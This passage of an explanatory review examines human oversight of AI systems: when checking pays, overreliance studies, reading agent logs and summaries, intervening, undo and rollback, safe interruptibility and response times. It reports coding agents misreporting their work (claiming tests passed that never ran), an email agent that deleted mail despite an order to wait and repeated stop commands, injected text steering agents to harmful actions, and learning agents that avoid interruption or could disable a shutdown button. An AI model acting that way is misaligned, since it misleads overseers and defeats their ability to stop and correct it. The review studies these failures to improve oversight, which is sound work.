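A check that costs less can be less worthwhile if it misses most errors. Again ignoring false alarms, a quick glance that costs 2 units and catches only a tenth of the errors has a benefit of 1 unit, so it loses money. The check that costs 5 units and catches 80 per cent has a benefit of 8, for a net gain of 3. Designers can therefore make checking worthwhile by lowering its cost, for example by placing the earlier scan beside the new one, or by raising the share of errors it catches.

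Knowing where the AI is weak helps the overseer choose which cases to check. Suppose that a tenth of the scans come from patients with recent surgery and the software gets 11 per cent of these wrong, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2 per cent, so checking every scan at a cost of 10 units each loses 2 units per scan. But before subtracting that cost, a check is worth 44 units on a scan taken after surgery and only 4 on any other. Over 1,000 scans, checking only the 100 taken after surgery gains 3,400 units, whereas checking all of them loses 2,000. However, checking only those 100 leaves 9 of the 20 errors unexamined, which a hospital may find unacceptable despite the net gain.

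People already make a rough version of this calculation. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had done well before. One described examining the AI's work at first and later deciding to "let it do it". If a run of good results lowers this person's estimate of the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 while the true rate stays at 2, a check worth 8 units appears to be worth 2, and skipping it is sensible given that estimate. Showing people the measured error rate would correct the estimate better than telling them to be careful.

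In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants who tried to check every test an AI had graded found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak.

### Do explanations, uncertainty displays and prompts reduce overreliance?

Gaube and colleagues list explainability and the communication of uncertainty as possible prerequisites for effective oversight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the AI and its reliability, often through explanations, and those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

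In 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied how explanations affect human-AI teams. Kim and colleagues describe a large body of work from before 2025 that suggests explanations make people more likely to follow an AI even when it is wrong.

Kim and colleagues then tested this with responses from language models. They gave 308 adults in the United States difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and showed them a response to each question from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong. Responses came either alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

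| What came with the AI's answer | Participants agreed when it was correct | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether or not it was right. Sources alone raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, although participants still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, which probably explains why participants found Theta's wrong answers more convincing than its correct ones when they saw only the answer.

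Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some said they distrusted any answer without sources, so they treated the links as a sign of quality rather than as evidence. Others used the links to check the answers. With sources, people spent about 11 seconds longer on correct answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones, perhaps because some found a conflict and tried to resolve it.

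Contradictions like the one about Brazil also helped people spot wrong answers. Participants agreed with 83 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70 per cent when it contradicted itself. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the questions may account for part of the difference.

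The evidence on uncertainty displays is mixed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on language models, but Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that only some kinds of uncertainty information lead to appropriate reliance. These findings can both hold because a display that makes people doubt every answer reduces reliance but only shifts their threshold for accepting answers, so they also reject more correct ones. To improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity), a display has to show more uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones.

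Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that interrupt a quick judgement to make the person reason about the case. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than standard explanations did. People often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that the effects vary with context and that in some studies the prompts made people defer to the AI more.

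The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, in which judging first did not help, supports the same conclusion. Thinking first helps only people who can reach a better answer alone and then stick with it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment that shows a similar gap between doubting an answer and acting on that doubt. Researchers planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers and recorded how 77 people used them. Participants who relied on the model least took care to understand the task, while the most reliant often skipped this step, copied whole paragraphs and accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it.

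### Why the results conflict

An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how much the task and the person matter. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

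Participants fixed between 8 and 75 per cent of the defects, depending on the task, so a researcher who had chosen different defects could have reached a very different conclusion about the same interface. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

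In the task that participants solved most often, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it wrongly ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it in seconds, because the balance should then be zero, but the person checking has to think of that test.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of these they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning an example. In 35 cases, they tested the task's own requirements in a way that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures therefore came from not knowing what to test. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not understand it, which is a failure of comprehension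 in Endsley's sense.

Participants who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Opening a source in the Theta experiment took much less effort, which helps to explain why the same kind of aid works in one study and fails in another. An aid probably reduces overreliance when it makes a decisive check easy for the person using it, and increases overreliance when it only makes the output more plausible. If so, a list of untested requirements could help a beginner more than a well-written explanation of the code.

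Feedback may also teach people what to test. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They recognised the defect more often when they checked, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of this improvement. The effect of a single visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this result is tentative.

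### Following an agent through many steps

An agent can take dozens of actions before anyone looks at the result. Its overseer might read the full log, the agent's summary or its plan, or follow links to the evidence behind its answer.

A log is the most complete record of what an agent did, but it is also the most tiring to read. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined logs from 96 tasks that agents carried out on websites. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person needed only about 3 of them to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, dead ends and failed attempts.

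Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise a web agent through a display that listed every step with screenshots and summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

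The display also mixed the record of events with the agent's account of them. One participant who was ordering food read that three items were in the basket and believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

Summaries are quicker to read but leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their recorded actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9 per cent of the actions. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 for reconstructing how many actions of each type the agent had taken.

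Any useful summary must omit most of the log, so the low percentage is not itself a fault. Some claims were unsupported, which is a more serious problem. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files, not run them.

Plans let people correct an agent before it starts. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) revised plans with their agents and steered the agents away from expected mistakes. Plans are less useful for finding out what an agent did afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 28 per cent of the steps they had planned. When an agent kept to its plan, its report matched its actions, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. Someone who compares the plan with the report could therefore find that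 they agree even when both differ from what the agent did.

However, departing from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Departures were therefore not a sign of bad work, and an alarm for every one would mostly waste the overseer's attention.

Showing the plan beside the agent's live actions can divide users' attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

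Links to evidence are meant to combine the brevity of a summary with the detail of a log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built three condensed displays by hand and tested them with 12 people. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between displays. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart encourages that mistake because it can show that the agent looked up a price without showing that it was the wrong price.

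The researchers then linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and tested this design against the ordinary display with 12 new participants. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design, down from 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent, up from 73. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary display. The new design put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, and the researchers suspect these ticks added to the false confidence.

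Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing users the web pages themselves. Their tool picks out the pages that support an agent's answer and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters in place. In one case, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user could see the wrong location, change it and find the right answer.

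In a test with 14 people, those who reached the correct answer took 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 with a list of links. They had the full log in both cases. When the agent was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the live pages and 17 of 28 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some people checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were correct.

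Both designs saved time and raised confidence but did not clearly help people catch more errors, though the studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit. If an organisation adopts such a display because its overseers feel more confident, they may approve the same mistakes faster.

Another approach is to have software pick out the decisions that deserve a person's attention. Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors on code in which a documented behaviour had changed but all existing tests still passed. For example, a scoring program might count answers with a similar meaning as correct when the specification demands an exact match. Their method groups the record into behaviours and links each one to its source. It helped most of the eight models tested to identify such decisions and locate the evidence. The researchers scored only the monitors, not the people who would use them.

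### Can an overseer rely on the model's stated reasoning?

The reasoning that many agents display as they work may not accurately explain why they did something. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite experiments from 2023 in which models' stated reasoning diverged from the process that produced their answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that later work has observed this even in highly capable models.

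Users may also see only part of the model's chain of thought in the text an agent displays, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners. Only 11.5 per cent of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any separate reasoning text, which was typically 40 characters long. The interviewed practitioners could use displayed reasoning only when they could keep up with it. One said that following an agent too closely turned them from a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

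An AI's stated reasoning is more useful for raising doubts about an answer than for confirming it. When a web agent had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum, it wrote "Answering using domain knowledge" in its reasoning. This meant that it had not looked the answer up, so anyone who read it would know to check. Reasoning that looks sound is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can produce it for a wrong answer too.

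To confirm an output, an overseer needs records that the model did not write, such as the list of commands it ran, the output of a test or the web page itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface should link each claimed result to the action that verified it and mark claims that have no such action. A programmer who reads "all tests pass" would then see either the test run or a warning that no tests were run.

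## Intervening safely

An overseer who understands a fault still has to act on it, and acting can itself cause harm. A radiologist who doubts one result can write a different report. But someone who doubts a car that is halfway through parking itself, or an AI agent that is halfway through rebooking a trip, has to consider how the intervention will leave things.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process. The automation resumes after a set time, an event or a single case. An emergency stop ends the process, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently. Adding water to one cup from an office coffee machine is an intervention, while changing the default for everyone is a reconfiguration. Herrmann wants the system to record interventions because if nearly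 everyone adds water, someone should change the default.

### From pausing to changing the rules

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they demand. The first three look like this in a car that parks itself and in a factory where AI predicts which pumps will fail:

| Level | Automatic parking (continuous control) | Pump maintenance (case-by-case decisions) |
|---|---|---|
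| 1. Pause or reject | The driver halts the car until a group of children has passed | The operator rejects a warning that a pump needs replacing |
| 2. Take over or modify | The driver steers by hand to keep the car off the soil around a tree | The operator orders an inspection instead of a replacement |
| 3. Change data, thresholds or rules | The driver tells the car to turn back further from the tree this time | The operator raises the pressure fluctuation at which this pump triggers a warning |

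At the fourth level, people change a setting to see what happens. The pump operator might check whether the higher threshold would have suppressed earlier warnings that proved correct. The fifth level covers changes to future operation, such as watering a garden less for several days. The sixth covers connected processes, where holding back one order may delay other deliveries.

Choosing a level requires some idea of where the fault lies. A car may head for the tree because its camera is dirty, it misreads the image or it has no rule about soil. If the camera is dirty, steering by hand will help, but a larger turning distance may not.

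Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments, and knows of no complete interface that offers them all. The order of the levels is also a poor guide to risk. Pausing is the easiest intervention, but a car that pauses while it blocks a traffic lane may be in more danger than one that finishes parking. Ignoring a pump warning as an experiment is reasonable if a spare pump is ready, but reckless if a failure would flood the plant.

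### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and ended its processes.

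The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue says her real inbox was too large for the agent's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. The software compressed the older text to make room and lost the instruction to wait for approval.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted a "huge chunk". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. All three accounts trace back to what Yue posted, which included screenshots of her orders to stop.

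The lost instruction explains why the deletions started, but not why the orders to stop failed. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a fixed command. If they were right, her longer messages may have gone to the model as ordinary text. People in a panic are unlikely to remember the exact word.

Afterwards, the agent saved the rule about approval in a file that survives compression. This makes the rule harder to lose, but the agent could still delete mail. If Yue had given it permission only to read and label messages, it could not have deleted any, even after losing the rule.

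### What a safe intervention needs

An overseer must be able to intervene quickly from wherever they are likely to be. Yue could message the agent from her phone but could not end its processes, so it kept deleting while she ran to stop it. Slow, expensive restarts can also deter people from intervening. Herrmann notes that people then avoid the emergency stop and let a doubtful process run or find a way around it.

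The control must also take effect every time. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to influence the system. A stop order in a chat can become a pseudo-option if it relies on the model making the mistake to read, interpret and follow it. A more dependable control works outside the model, by ending its process or revoking its mailbox access, and then shows whether any actions are still under way.

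People need to know when an intervention begins and ends. Some lorry drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway slip roads, because cars that pull in close ahead trigger unwanted braking. They sometimes forget to switch it back on, which leaves them without protection against a rear-end collision. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time and signals when it is active again.

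Automatic resumption suits a useful safeguard that someone suspends briefly, but it would be dangerous for a process stopped because it is doing harm. If Yue's agent had resumed by itself after ten minutes, it might have gone back to deleting email. A process stopped because of a fault should stay stopped until a person restarts it.

Everyone affected should be able to see who is in control. If a parking system has handed the steering back but the driver thinks the car still has it, nobody is steering. When a resident overrides a burglar alarm, the security company must also be able to verify that it was the resident.

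Overseers make mistakes too, and the section on detecting errors showed how harmful wrong overrides can be. They therefore need a way to undo their interventions. A pump operator who raises a threshold and forgets the old value may leave the pump without a useful warning. Herrmann proposes an interface that stores the previous state.

The remaining property is that the intervention ends in a safe state, one that people can leave as it is without further harm. Switching the system off may not achieve this.

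### When switching off causes harm

A car that loses power on a motorway becomes an obstacle, so a safe stop means slowing down and leaving the traffic lane. Stopping software in the middle of a task can also cause harm. If an agent rebooking a trip has cancelled the old flight but not yet bought the new one, ending its process leaves the traveller with no flight.

Switching off the head-CT software could also do harm. If the worklist goes back to the order of arrival, a patient with a bleed may wait behind twenty patients without one. The hospital reaches a safe state only if its radiologists know the software is off and enough of them are available to read the scans promptly.

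A designer therefore has to identify the safe stopping points for each stage of a task. Reordering the steps sometimes creates more of them. If the agent buys the new flight before it cancels the old one, the traveller always has a flight, though they briefly pay for two.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) builds this idea into its definition of an interruption, which replaces the agent's own behaviour with another policy (a rule for choosing actions). For a robot at the edge of a cliff, that policy might be to step back, which may be safer than freezing.

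Stopping is one of several options, and each has its own dangers:

| Option | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | Harm is continuing and the current state is safe to leave | Half-finished work, or a slow restart that deters people from stopping |
| Pause it | The overseer needs time to look | Circumstances change while the process waits, and it resumes with an outdated plan |
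| Roll back to an earlier state | The overseer knows which earlier state was sound | The rollback erases other people's later work, or misses effects outside the system |
| Confine its effects in advance | Designers can foresee the worst effects | The limits block useful work or leave a gap |
| Hand over to a person | The person can do the task and knows its current state | The person takes over a half-finished task without understanding it |

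These options work best in combination. For example, a person could pause the inbox agent, restore the deleted messages from a backup and let the agent continue without permission to delete. Handover needs the most preparation. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe transfer requires sufficient situation awareness, which takes time to build.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and can then delete it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive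 cost.

A sent email is harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes a message intentionally sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone later deletes the stored copy. Which view is more useful depends on what the message says. A correction can repair most of the damage from a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to a stranger.

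Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever performs the undo must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Moving an email to a bin that keeps everything can meet all three. Permanently deleting it without a backup fails the first, and sending an email to a stranger fails the third.

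Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The ratio roughly indicates how hard it will be to change course, but it doesn't account for how severe an irreversible action is or how often the agent takes it. For example, an agent with 19 such tools out of 20 has a ratio of 0.95, even if the twentieth tool deletes customer records and the agent uses it every hour.

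An action's name also doesn't show how reversible it is. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. The tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain form, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use. When one of the two rated a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. One cause was disagreement about whether to assume that outsiders had seen a change. An organisation should therefore test the undo it plans to rely on, in the software it uses.

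### Undo and rollback for agents

Most of the recent designs borrow ideas from databases. In a "saga", a pattern from 1987, each step of a long task has a second action that compensates for it if the task fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt such ideas to language-model agents. SagaLLM (2025) works out the compensating actions when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. In STRATUS (2026), a separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions, and the system keeps or reverts each group of actions based on a measure of severity.

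Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a flight and then a transfer from the airport should cancel the transfer first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also handles this outside the language model. The system records key events in a log and works backwards through it when a task becomes unrecoverable. Its tests include tasks where a late step fails with no alternative, so the agent has to undo several successful steps. A log outside the model would survive a loss of memory like the one in Yue's case.

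Undoing everything an agent has done can waste good work. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for handling users who change their minds partway through a task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, compensates for what followed and continues from there. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent undid everything and started again. An AI judge rated the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively. An agent that knew the final instruction from the start scored 3.79.

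The saving was smaller than these figures suggest. The partial method processed about 17 per cent more text than a full restart, partly because a model has to judge which actions conflict with the new instruction. Every new instruction in the tests was designed to conflict with the first compensable action, and the tools were simulated. The partial method helps most when completed steps are expensive or other people have already begun to rely on them.

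A rollback also has to keep the agent's memory consistent with the world. If the software restores the files but not the memory, the agent may treat work as finished when that work no longer exists. If it restores only the memory, the agent may make the same payment twice. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files and memory together and keeps a record of what went wrong in the earlier attempt.

Undo can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else in a different paragraph, and then restored the saved original. The later edit disappeared in all four versions of the test. Software that compared the versions of the file removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When the agent and the other person had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

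In a database, undoing an agent's work by removing a table it had created also erased a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a test that only compared those two states. In the version-control program Git, the usual undo command removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place.

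Restoring a file on one computer does not retract a published release, and cancelling an agent's action does not remove data that others have copied. An overseer who sees "undo complete" and assumes that a payment has been reversed may not contact the bank in time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing undo by its consequences. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback window that previews which steps the software would restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse.

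*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on persistent agents and found some form of rollback in only 27. Those 27 include systems that correct only the agent's own memory, and even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent itself can request a rollback to an earlier state when it keeps repeating itself or when its work relies on an assumption it now believes is wrong. This may save an overseer some work, but it depends on the agent noticing its own mistake. An agent that has lost an instruction has no reason to request a rollback, so the overseer needs a separate control.

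### Confining effects in advance

The possibility of undo affects how much checking an action deserves beforehand. In the previous section's example, a check was worth p × H × b = 8 units. Suppose someone always discovers the error later and can recover a share r of the loss. The check beforehand is then worth

p × H × b × (1 − r)

If undoing the action recovers 90 per cent of the loss, the value of checking first falls from 8 units to 0.8. A check that uses 5 units is worthwhile before an irreversible action but not before this reversible one.

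Waghmare and Sufi turn this principle into a policy. An agent may read freely, and it may make restorable changes if it tells the user afterwards. It must ask before a compensable action, unless the user has approved a budget for such actions. It must also ask before any action that is hard to recover from, and it may never take an irreversible one on its own. A risky edit can count as restorable if the software saves the earlier state first. If the save fails, the stricter rule applies.

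Such a policy takes up people's attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of 2,158 agent runs to see where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. In 29 of the runs, text planted in the material the agent was reading had led it to take a harmful action that the researchers could identify.

| Rule for when to ask | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 |
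|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| The full policy, which also guards against leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

The full policy paused 11 more harmful actions than the second rule, with only nine more requests for approval. It caught all 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible data leak, since an agent can include information in the web address. But the policy still interrupted people about 1.6 times per ordinary run, and a replay cannot show whether they would have refused the harmful actions or approved them out of habit.

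Limiting an agent's permissions avoids some of these requests, because an agent that cannot delete email never needs to ask whether to delete it. This works best when the job doesn't require the dangerous action. An agent that pays invoices must be able to pay them, so its limits might be a maximum amount, a list of approved recipients or a delay during which someone can cancel.

### Safe interruptibility

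The controls described so far depend on the AI not working against them. An agent that learns from rewards might learn to resist these controls, because an interruption usually reduces its reward.

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore yields about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A more capable agent might instead learn to disable the shutdown button.

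An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not bias what it learns in the long run. It should eventually behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) aims for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

In their formal account, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own policy π with an interruption policy π_INT. The agent then acts according to the mixture

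θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π

Here I is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the press takes effect. If θ were always 1, the interruptions could keep the agent from exploring enough to learn its task. So θ starts lower and rises towards 1.

Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it. An interruption changes what the agent does but not which action is best, so the estimate stays sound. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. If interruptions often force a poor action, Sarsa learns to assign low values to the situations that lead to interruptions, and so avoids those situations. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning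 is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen without the interruption. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment.

These results concern the long run, but an overseer may need the button on the first day. One of the schedules in the proofs sets θ to 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps, where log is the natural logarithm. After a million steps, a press would still have a 7 per cent chance of failing at any given step. Holding the button down would soon work, because failures are independent from step to step, but an engineer would hardly accept an emergency stop that works this way.

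The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. All the results assume that the designers have specified the right reward. The results leave open whether safe interruptibility extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, and to interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at two. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, as not safely interruptible without modification.

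*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the property as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their creators correct their mistakes. Interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, and does not ensure that the button works, that the overseer presses it in time or that the system ends up in a safe state. It would probably not have saved Yue's inbox, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent had learned to resist interruption. She needed a stop control on her phone that worked independently of the model, and an agent without permission to delete.

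## Acting in time

Summer Yue knew what her agent was doing and how to end it, yet it went on deleting email until she reached her computer. Whether an overseer can act in time depends on the time budget, which runs from the first available sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more. The budget has to cover six delays:

time budget ≥ signalling + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect

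Suppose an agent is clearing out old files and starts on the wrong folder, deleting 10 files a second. In this illustration the delays come to 45 seconds:

| Delay | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | The monitoring software collects events and updates the screen | 5 |
| Noticing | The overseer looks up from other work | 12 |
| Understanding | The overseer sees which folder is shrinking and realises it is the wrong one | 15 |
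| Deciding | The overseer considers whether stopping could do harm | 5 |
| Acting | The overseer finds the stop control and presses it | 6 |
| Taking effect | The agent's process ends | 2 |

By then 450 files are gone. An overseer who decided instantly would still lose 400, and one who also understood the problem instantly would still lose 250.

The time an overseer has to act depends on how many files the organisation can tolerate losing. If it can tolerate losing 100, the overseer has 10 seconds. If it needs every file, the overseer has practically no time, because the first sign of the fault is that a file is already gone. Training can't make a person fast enough to prevent that loss.

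### Four ways to gain time

Designers can limit the loss by slowing the action. If the agent deletes one file a second instead of ten, the same overseer, who takes 45 seconds to respond, loses 45 files instead of 450, but deleting 3,000 files takes 50 minutes instead of 5. A rate of about two files a second would keep the loss below 100 files.

They can also delay the effect. If the software holds every deletion for 60 seconds, an overseer who responds in 45 can cancel the whole queue before any file is lost. This works only if the screen shows deletions when they enter the queue, because an overseer who first notices a missing file is too late to cancel its deletion.

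Making the action reversible gains far more time. If the agent moves files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, the time budget grows from seconds to weeks. But a program that needs the 450 files may fail while they are out of their folder, so the limits of undo described in the previous section still apply.

The fourth option is to have the person decide earlier. The agent lists the files it intends to delete and waits for a decision, which the overseer can take as long to make as the job allows. But the overseer has to spot the mistake in a list, before anything has visibly gone wrong, and few people will read 3,000 file names carefully. A summary by folder would probably expose the mistake sooner.

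Physical tasks offer fewer of these options. Nobody can undo a collision, and a car that slows down to give its driver time to think may get in the way of the traffic behind it.

### How long a handover takes

Some of the most extensive measurements of human response times come from automated driving, where a car prompts its driver to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and asked them to resume driving in non-emergency conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual responses ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds. The mean in the earlier studies reviewed in the paper was only about 3 seconds.

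*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. When the average take-over time was longer, the times usually varied more as well.

The spread of response times matters because a design that allows only for the average leaves too little time for slower responses. Suppose the median response to the 60-second hold on deletions takes 45 seconds, and the times have a long tail of slow ones (a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale). About 28 per cent of responses would then come too late. The hold would have to last about 102 seconds for 95 per cent to arrive in time.

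Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel without being in control of the car. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A study that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel misses this period.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows for drivers who never respond. Except in cases such as a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins stopping itself. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer than that, so the rule depends on the car being able to reach a safe state without the driver.

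These times are probably too short for most other kinds of oversight. A driver in a simulator sits at the controls, expects a request to take over, and has practised driving for years. Someone who oversees an AI agent may be in another room and first has to find out what the agent has done. In the experiments described earlier, people needed about four minutes to spot a web agent's wrong answer, and programmers who caught a hidden defect spent nearly 11 minutes on the task. The file example allows 15 seconds for understanding, which assumes a very obvious mistake.

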